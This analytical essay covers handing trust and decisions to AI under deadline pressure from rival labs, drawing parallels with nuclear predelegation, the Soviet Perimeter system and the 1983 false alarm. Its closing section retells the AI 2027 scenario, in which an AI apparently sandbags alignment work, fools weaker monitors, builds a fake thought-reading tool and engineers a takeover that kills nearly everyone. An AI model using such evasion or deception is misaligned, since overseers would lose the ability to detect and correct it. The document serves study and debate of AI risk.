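# Handing decisions to AI for lack of time: rogue superintelligence and rival labs as the motive

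## The argument from lack of time

In writing on AI safety, a handoff is when people give AI systems a position of trust, the power to make important decisions, or both. A company might let its own AIs choose its lines of research, decide when to release the next model and handle its dealings with governments. A government might do something similar with its military planning. In 2026 several researchers wrote about one of many possible reasons for a handoff, which is the fear that a danger is coming from outside and that humans are too slow to deal with it.

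Suppose a lab leads the field by three months, and the managers of its closest rival take few precautions. The lab's staff expect that soon after the rival catches up, it will build a superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) that nobody can control. In those three months the lab has to find out whether its own newest models are safe, design better safeguards, work out how to train a successor it can rely on, negotiate with the rival and persuade at least one government to act. A safety staff of 200 can do fifty person-years of work in that time, and the job may well require more. The lab also owns AIs that work much faster than its staff, can be copied by the thousand, and have behaved well in every test so far. It has to decide whether to let them take over the work and stop checking each step.

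The three months are the lab's *lead time*, which is how long the leading project has before a rival reaches the same capability. The danger from the rival is an *exogenous risk*, meaning one from outside the project making the decision. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny also include among these risks hostile states, terrorists misusing AI, a collapse in people's ability to tell what is true, and dangers unrelated to AI.

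The opposing risk is *loss-of-control risk*, the danger that the project's own AIs escape human control. This might happen if they are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended. The worst case is *scheming*, where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. A misaligned AI acting outside anyone's control is a rogue AI. The usual protection is *oversight*, in which people, or weaker AIs they have reason to trust, check an AI's actions before or while they take effect. Oversight takes time, which the lab lacks.

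### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people put AIs in a position to seize control and rely on them not to. In a *decision handoff*, people let AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race to superintelligence.

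People can hand over trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase has handed over some trust, because the AI could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. A programmer who accepts whatever the AI suggests about how to organise the files has handed over some decisions. People argue about the large-scale cases, where AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, or already steer the course of society.

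Kokotajlo explains decision handoff with the example of a child king who relies on a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and can mostly ignore the king's. One reader of the post added that a president who makes every decision personally, but from briefings that an AI wrote, may have handed over decisions without appearing to.

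An actor can hand over trust without handing over decisions. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive is honest and would leave if told to, but still not want that person in charge because the candidate likes risk more than the board does. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine the reverse, in which AIs decide everything but are guarded so tightly that they could not take over. A lab in a hurry wants faster decisions, and it may hand over trust only because it knows no other way to get them. Kokotajlo guesses that most powerful actors will hand over trust too early and decisions too late, so they would carry the risk for a while without getting much of the speed.

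Onni, a commenter on the post, found the notion of trust handoff too vague to identify a particular event. Kokotajlo mentions, as one ideal, an arrangement in which AIs watch one another so well that people never hand over trust. Elsewhere, the post places a system of diverse AIs watching one another at the far end of trust handoff, so it is unclear whether such a system involves a handoff. The same question arises in human society. A company's employees could together wreck it, and a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed over trust.

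Onni also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing over trust, and worried that the vagueness lets people switch claims in a debate. Someone can claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable and then, when challenged, defend only the much weaker claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all coordinated. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI holds power or many competing ones do.

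Kokotajlo liked the comparison with the working class, admitted he was somewhat dissatisfied with the terms and asked for better ones. The objection seems right about how events would unfold. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap for a responsible lab. They expect companies to drift into handing over decisions as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing, so there may be no specific date when the handover happens. But a lab can still ask, in any given week, whether it could stop its AIs if it wanted to. The distinction is therefore one of degree, which is enough for the argument from lack of time.

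### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A danger from outside has a deadline. Unless someone deals with it by a certain date, catastrophe becomes likely.
2. People cannot do the necessary work by that date.
3. AIs can.
4. Oversight strict enough to stop a scheming AI would slow the AIs so much that they too would miss the date.
5. The AIs are trustworthy enough that handing over is a smaller risk than leaving the outside danger alone.

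So the lab should hand over, and soon.

Greenblatt and Stastny accept the conclusion for a lab that is badly rushed and cannot get more time, though they do not argue for it in their post. They write that handing over decisions in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better. Their plan is mostly about how to make a rushed handover go less badly.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To estimate the deadline, the lab needs to know how many chips the rival has, what it is training, how seriously it takes safety, and how fast its AIs would improve once they were doing the research themselves. It also needs to know whether an agreement or a law could change the date. Lead time alone does not determine when the danger arrives because, as Redwood Research notes, there might be a substantial delay between a handoff and the first catastrophic outside risk.

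Whether people are too slow is a more ordinary planning question. To answer it, a lab has to list the tasks, estimate the hours each will take, and decide which must be finished by the deadline. Until it has done this, it does not know that it is short of time, even if its staff feel hurried.

The claim that AIs could do the work in time is harder to test, because much of the work is *conceptual*, such as strategy or philosophy, and its quality is hard to check. A high score in programming is weak evidence that an AI can do this kind of work. A record of forecasts scored against what happened would be better evidence, as would advice on past decisions whose results the AI had not seen.

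A lab can measure how much human review slows its AIs down by giving them the same task with and without review and comparing the time taken. It can also count how many planted acts of sabotage the reviewers catch. These measurements are harder to make for tasks that the reviewers don't understand.

Evidence for trusting the AIs would come from tests of their behaviour, study of their internal workings, and any sabotage attempts the lab has caught. But an honest AI and a competent schemer would both produce a clean record. The last step is also a comparison, so it requires an estimate of what happens if the lab keeps control and runs out of time.

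### A rogue system or a winning rival

Writers on this subject tend to treat a rogue superintelligence and a rival lab as one danger. To a large extent they are, because the lab fears its rival mainly for what the rival may build. The AI 2040 roadmap predicts that if making AI safe stays expensive, competitors who are racing hard will decline to pay the expense of using safety methods, even if the leader shares them for free, and will then "turn into a rogue AI with high probability". If a rival is close behind and its managers are careless, they could cause this without intending any harm.

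A different fear is that the rival will keep control of its AI and use it to win. This is the fear in the US Department of War (2026) memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Secretary of War sent to military leaders on 9 January 2026. The Secretary describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", asks for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

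The memo is about adopting AI quickly and does not propose giving up control, although one of its projects would develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy repeats the trade-off. It also calls for AI agents aboard warships and with Marine units, in systems that keep working when the enemy jams communications. So a government has already cited a race as a reason to accept lower standards for its AIs, in order to prevent an adversary's victory.

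A lab can have both fears at once, but they are reasons for different actions. Giving a rival its best safety methods can reduce the danger that the rival will lose control of its AI, but it may also help the rival win.

The two motives also require different comparisons. A lab that fears a rogue AI risks much the same harm whether or not it hands over decisions, since handing them to a scheming AI would create the threat it was trying to prevent, perhaps sooner. It can therefore mostly compare probabilities. A government that fears defeat also has to judge how bad an adversary's victory would be compared with a takeover by its own AI, and people will disagree about that even if they agree on every probability.

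### Other reasons for the same act

Most handoffs of decisions to AI today have nothing to do with catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic changed how its programming assistant, Claude Code, asks for permission. The assistant used to ask users to approve individual actions. By default on several paid plans, an automated check now reviews the actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In Kokotajlo's terms this is a small decision handoff, and the motives are convenience and output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as reasons that users approved 97% of the requests anyway and that, among business customers, those who used the automatic mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

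Anthropic spent several months testing before it made the change. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

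These figures warrant some caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were working in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, Anthropic changed the default after measuring how useful human approval was and comparing it with the alternative, and the timing did not depend on any outside danger. It left users free to change the default back and advised them to review high-stakes actions themselves.

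Kokotajlo says another motive is to ensure that promises are kept. Two countries that do not trust each other's leaders to keep an agreement might both trust AIs trained to keep it.

Other people want a handoff because they think AIs would govern better. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could decide faster. The point about speed overlaps with the argument from lack of time, because very rapid technological change may call for decisions quicker than any human can make. But most of the case would stand even if there were no rival and no deadline.

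This difference affects the conditions they set for handing over decisions. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence against scheming, a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company, and a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AIs. AIs should then take over most decisions only once they display "immense cognitive superiority". Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this may take a long time, and mentions 500 years. Greenblatt and Stastny, who are planning for a rush, would hand over to AIs roughly as capable as top human experts. One reason is safety, since weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming, but the handover would happen much earlier.

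A little arithmetic shows why fear of a deadline lowers the bar. Call the chance that the AIs are scheming *p*, and assume that handing over to schemers always ends in catastrophe. Call the chance that honest AIs fail to stop the outside danger *r*, and the chance of catastrophe if people keep control *q*. Handing over is then the smaller risk when

p + (1 − p) × r < q

which is the same as saying that *p* must be below (q − r) / (1 − r).

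To take invented numbers, if a lab thinks that keeping control carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and that honest AIs would cut this to 10%, it should hand over decisions even when the chance that the AIs are scheming is as high as 44%. If keeping control carries only a 2% chance of catastrophe and honest AIs would cut this to 1%, the lab should hand over only when the chance of scheming is about 1% or less. The AIs could be identical in both cases, with only the lab's estimate of the outside danger differing. A lab that overestimates that danger will therefore accept AIs that are more likely to be scheming, without having learned anything new about them.

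The deadline also leaves the lab less time to find out more about *p*. Redwood Research calls the point at which handing over starts to look better than the alternatives the "indifference point", and warns that this point "might eventually be extremely risky as we run out of time". The AI 2040 roadmap is written for a responsible lab with a lead of one to twelve months. It accepts substantial risk because the outside risks are higher, and does not expect the lab to learn with much confidence how large its own risk is. In the roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

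Kokotajlo's post says that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. One of the Redwood post's two writers disagreed in a reply, arguing that handing over may well be a good idea while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. Another reply read, "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs", and added that a thing does not become reasonable because people are probably going to do it. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks there are centuries to spare, allows an exception, writing that people should not hand over until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse".

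## Nuclear launch: delegating because missiles arrive too fast

The nuclear powers have faced a real version of this choice since the 1950s. They have had to decide in advance who, or what, would order a counterattack if incoming missiles killed their leaders or left them too little time to respond.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the general problem in a 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is faster than they are. They may be able to understand everything it does, but only after it has finished. He compared them to a driver who reacts once the car has hit the wall. An off switch helps only if the operator learns in time that something is wrong. The owner of an automated bottle factory might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before finding out that production should have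 stopped six months earlier.

Wiener expected that learning machines might one day program "the pushing of the button" in a nuclear war. The machines could not learn from experience, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Engineers would have to train them on war games instead. If the scoring differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure of a machine's purpose beforehand when its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can step in.

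Military planners also assumed that people are slow, but they had the opposite worry, that people would keep control and be too slow to use it.

### Minutes to decide

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, gives the flight time as about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and about 15 for a missile launched from a submarine. It also quotes an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Leaders have only part of that time to decide, because sensors must first detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and the order must then reach the crews.

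A government that waits for incoming missiles to land may lose the weapons it meant to retaliate with, everyone who has the authority to use them, or both.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case the country's leadership was lost, a practice called predelegation. In late 1956 he approved instructions that let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By late 1959 he had extended the permission to the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), the instructions applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not allow a decision by the president or a successor.

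Eisenhower went over the drafts repeatedly, tightening the language so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation" (William Burr, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, 2001). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

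The instructions still covered more than a surprise attack on Washington. They mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. Burr writes that if Warsaw Pact troops had suddenly overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe would have had the authority to use nuclear weapons first.

Later officials kept the arrangement even though they thought it dangerous. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president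 should decide. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which the National Security Archive describes as "basically the same". Research by the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair indicates that predelegation, which gave each commander only temporary authority, lasted at least until the late 1980s.

### The Soviet system, step by step

The Soviet Union had less warning than the United States because it had no radars stationed far forward. It also feared a strike that would kill its leaders before they could respond. Its answer was a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. The fullest accounts come from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, who interviewed people who had designed and operated it, and from Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, who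 worked from Soviet documents, memoirs and interviews. Put together, they give roughly this sequence:

1. When warning of an attack arrived, the Soviet leaders would hold a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made them able to. It did not order a launch.
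2. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to act later, under set conditions. Blair describes the General Staff activating a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
3. Equipment at the post had to detect nuclear explosions. It also had to register a loss of contact with the leadership and the General Staff. As long as contact held, the decision stayed with the leaders.
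4. If both conditions were met, the post could issue the launch order. A small crew sat in its bunker.
5. The order went by radio to special communications rockets. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these broadcast launch signals straight to the nuclear missiles, bypassing the local crews.

The Soviets rehearsed part of this on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual. Blair later learned from interviews that the first was a communications rocket, which had relayed the launch order to the second.

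Accounts differ on how much the crew in the bunker would have decided. Blair writes that the crew had "certain mechanical procedures" to carry out and that everything else was automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009) that the power to launch would pass to a junior official. Podvig considers the crew's degree of freedom unknown, but is firmer that the system never ran fully automatically. Soviet planners discussed a mode with perhaps no human involved, which leaders would switch on in a tense period while telling the adversary that they had done so, but the leadership did not support the idea enough. According to Daily Kos (2009), the Soviets drew up plans for complete automation but dropped them because leaving the decision to computers seemed too risky.

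### Whether Perimeter bought time

Thompson argues that the Soviets built Perimeter to give their own leaders more time, although it looks like a device for fighting faster. Suppose Soviet radar shows an American strike. The leaders believe they have ten minutes to retaliate before they die, but the radar may have picked up a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, they can wait and see, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and they are killed. Thompson thinks the system made the world safer overall.

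The interviewer found it odd that the Soviets kept a deterrent secret. Thompson replied that they were secretive by habit, that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system, and that its purpose was to restrain Moscow. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the country's launch systems, called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012). His reason was that such a system deters only an adversary who knows about it.

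Podvig agrees that Soviet leaders could wait, but Perimeter was only one of the reasons. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to plan on absorbing an attack and then retaliating, and it built hardened silos to make this possible. In one Soviet document, the assumption was that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that expects that much to survive is under little pressure to fire its missiles before it loses them. Perimeter was meant for the remaining danger that nobody would be left to order retaliation.

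Waiting carried a risk of accidental launch. Blair thought nobody could know how large the risk was, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when the leaders would have activated the system. An accidental nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, combined with a communications failure, could in principle have satisfied both conditions.

Perimeter could slow a crisis only because it took effect after the leaders had lost the ability to decide. Most proposed handoffs to AI would take effect while the people in charge are still alive and able to decide, so Perimeter gives little reason to hope that they would slow events.

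### An American proposal

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They worried that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. These weapons might also destroy parts of the network of sensors, communications and people that the president relies on to do this. An adversary who believed this might be tempted to strike first.

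They considered three other solutions. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and respond afterwards. It could spend more on intelligence and attack first if it saw an enemy preparing to strike. Or it could place its own missiles close to its adversaries, leaving them equally short of time, in the hope that they would agree to arms control.

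Under the automated option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI would then detect an attack, choose from the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". In Kokotajlo's terms, this is a decision handoff. The president would have approved every option, but anyone trying to predict whether the United States would launch would have to study the software.

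The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin call AI "no panacea" and say they mainly want the country to take the problem of shrinking time seriously, whichever solution it picks. They admit that a machine cannot practise nuclear war repeatedly, as a program practises Go, a difficulty Wiener raised in 1960. They also concede that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

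The article drew a quick response. Matt Field's report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Strangelove redux* (2019), summed up the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. Luke O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue".

One option Lowther and McGiffin consider, building forces that can survive a first strike, is a good argument against automating the response. If enough weapons will survive, the president does not have to answer within six minutes. In the arithmetic given earlier, survivable forces lower *q*, the chance of catastrophe if people keep control, and so weaken the case for handing control to AI. The United States already keeps part of its arsenal on submarines at sea, where a strike on the mainland would not reach it. Lowther and McGiffin object that this approach means accepting many American deaths,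 the possible loss of the leadership and a radical change to a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

The objection about deaths applies to their automated system too, since a counterattack does not stop missiles already in the air. Automation could save those lives only by deterring the attack. The possible loss of the leadership is a real problem, but Eisenhower and the Soviets both found ways to prepare for it without letting software decide whether a warning was true.

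### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that satellites had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning, which went automatically to the next command centre. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could also see the images from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm any launches. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

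Petrov later gave several reasons. A surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. The warning system was also new and known to make mistakes. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the usual account, which credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff without Petrov's help, and there is no evidence that anyone there was thinking of acting on it. The most they could have done was issue the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for explosions on Soviet territory. Officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever Petrov reported.

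On this reading, a procedure that left time for judgement mattered more than one man's judgement. Other incidents support this reading. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling anyone while showing the system to a visiting party official. The program set off a warning of a Chinese missile attack, and the warning reached the General Staff. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

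An automated system might also have handled the 1983 false alarm correctly. Its designers could have required confirmation from radar, or programmed it to classify a warning of only a few missiles as probably false. But they would have had to anticipate the problem, whereas Petrov could draw on general knowledge that nobody had entered into a computer.

Podvig notes that the officers widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable, so they were sceptical of strange signals. That scepticism may not last, because people who work with an AI that is nearly always right will have less reason to doubt it when it is wrong, much as Anthropic's testers grew less careful as they handled more permission requests.

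### Human control as official policy

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint political statement, without a treaty or any way to check compliance.

In the same month Russia amended its nuclear doctrine. Since 2020 the doctrine had listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, and the new version added a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as allowing a launch on warning alone, though he thinks it may be meant mainly to keep adversaries uncertain. Even when humans fully control a launch on warning, they may have only minutes to decide.

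Much of the writing from 2026 is about what happens before the final decision. The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, and Rana Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented. If this exposed false alarms sooner, leaders would have more time. Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue instead that existing AI could speed up escalation, amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

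The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems and that the safeguards are not ready. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for new ways they could fail.

A promise of human control does little to settle this disagreement, because a president with six minutes and one summary from an AI can keep that promise by simply approving its recommendation.

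Another possible motive for automating is to make nuclear threats more effective, which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue AI could do in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). An adversary may doubt that a leader would carry out a terrible threat, but has less reason for doubt if a machine will do it. A government with this motive would want to automate even if it had plenty of time to decide.

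### How far the comparison holds

In both the nuclear and AI cases, a rival's speed sets the deadline, and a government or lab can shorten its rival's deadline as well as its own. Lowther and McGiffin's idea of basing missiles near an adversary was meant to shorten the adversary's deadline, which would give the adversary the same reason to automate that they gave for the United States. Likewise, a lab that speeds up because it fears a rival may push that rival to hand decisions to AI sooner.

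Nuclear planners knew their deadline far better than an AI lab could know its own. Engineers can measure how long a missile takes to arrive, but a lab has to guess when a competitor will build a dangerous AI, and could be wrong by years.

Perimeter also followed fixed rules and had no goals of its own, so it could malfunction but could not behave well in a test in order to gain power later. Its risks were therefore an engineering problem. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic asteroid collision. A lab has no comparable way to limit the chance that its AIs are scheming. Perimeter's task was also narrow, because it could pass on only one kind of order, under conditions its designers had written down. A lab would be handing over research, strategy and negotiations with no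 clear end.

Eisenhower's commanders are the closer parallel on the question of trust. They had their own aims and opinions, and Bundy feared that a commander would act on them. Eisenhower relied on choosing a few senior officers, and he told the Pentagon to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. A lab can question its AIs in the same way, but it has much less reason to believe the answers.

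## The AI 2027 scenario: keeping a suspect AI because China is close behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain has good reason to distrust its best AI but feels it has no time to investigate further. The story splits into two endings at a committee vote in October 2027.

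AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation, and says that much of it is guesswork. It can't show that people would behave this way, but it spells out who decides, what they know and what they fear.

### The race in August and September 2027

By August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, and all American companies together have 70%. China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. Chinese spies and hackers stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February and gave it to DeepCent, which is now two months behind. OpenBrain's AIs make its research on algorithms 25 times as fast, while DeepCent's make its research 10 times as fast, so the gap will probably grow.

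The White House still worries about losing the lead. One contingency plan is to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to transfer other American companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power to 50%. Another plan is for the Pentagon to attack Chinese datacentres. China, which fears losing the race, approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

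A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, which they think is unlikely. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI would escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody knows how to prevent that, so the officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where something looks suspicious. They seem to give less thought to a rogue AI that stays where it is, does its job well and waits.

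In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and its staff can barely follow the work. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, because it is an excellent hacker and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. In the terms Kokotajlo used later, this is already a large trust handoff, made partly out of fear of a rival and before the committee that will vote on Agent-4 exists.

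### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain's safety team has not caught Agent-4 in an obvious act of sabotage. What it has is circumstantial.

When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about these subjects when it does safety research, but the probes detect such thoughts during unrelated work too.

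The team has also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and found that its methods could not reliably correct or catch them. Agent-4's good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that it isn't scheming, though this result does not show that it is.

Less worried colleagues reply that the probes often raise false alarms. They add that Agent-4 could do little harm anyway, because it runs in secure datacentres where copies of an older model, Agent-3, check every line of code it writes. But Agent-4 is much cleverer than Agent-3 and can make itself look good to Agent-3.

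The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. While OpenBrain's leaders hesitate, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds to the public anger by setting up an Oversight Committee that includes government employees and the company's leaders. The worried researchers brief the committee, but the OpenBrain and Pentagon officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power if research slowed down.

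The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

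### What the committee takes for granted

The case for keeping Agent-4 closely follows the argument from lack of time. China will catch up by a certain date, people can't do the research fast enough to stay ahead, and Agent-4 can. Another premise is that strict oversight would slow the research too much. The chief executive is more optimistic than the argument requires, since his compromise assumes that OpenBrain can monitor Agent-4 adequately and keep nearly all of the speed.

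The last step in the argument is that Agent-4 is trustworthy enough to make keeping it the smaller risk. The executives' only support for this is that nobody has proved otherwise. But if the evidence is inconclusive, the committee does not know how likely Agent-4 is to be scheming and should not act as though the chance were low.

The deadline also looks less fixed than the committee assumes. Nobody in the story works out how much of its lead OpenBrain would lose under the safety team's proposal. In June, when OpenBrain was relying on Agent-3, its research already ran at 10 times the normal speed, the same as DeepCent's in August. If OpenBrain had gone back to Agent-3 and both companies had stayed at that speed, the gap would have remained two months. DeepCent's AIs would have improved in the meantime, so OpenBrain would probably have lost some of its lead, but not all of it at once.

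The executives mention only sabotage and a treaty, but the White House also had its August plan to pool American datacentres, which would have more than doubled OpenBrain's computing power. China had already asked for talks, and by October it was publicly calling for a pause along with India, Israel and Russia.

### If the committee votes to continue

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the written principles Agent-4 is meant to follow and retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away. But Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." Agent-4 is scheming, so the last step of the argument was false.

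Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Older models still monitor everything, but Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agents 3 and 4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outclassed. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test, but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

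In November DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader, who fears both losing and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In October their reason for not stopping was that China was too close. If they still see no need to stop now that China is further behind, lack of time was not their only motive.

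The trust handoff is nearly complete by December 2027, which AI 2027 calls probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The decision handoff takes longer. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Kokotajlo later guessed that most powerful actors would hand over trust before decisions.

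Agent-5 then uses the same fear that helped it gain power. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. The Chinese AIs tell their government the same about America. Both countries build weapons much faster until the AIs arrange a false peace. In 2030, the successor the AIs designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

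### If the committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the memory its copies share, so that they have to write to one another in English and weaker models can read the messages. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, multiplying its alignment expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies can't agree on a story, so they tell lies that contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts them down.

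The next model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in readable English, so people can follow its thinking. It makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In November, with DeepCent catching up, the President largely follows the White House's August plan and transfers most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. OpenBrain has still lost its lead by December because of the slowdown. It then builds Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable, and uses its extra computing power to regain a narrow lead by February.

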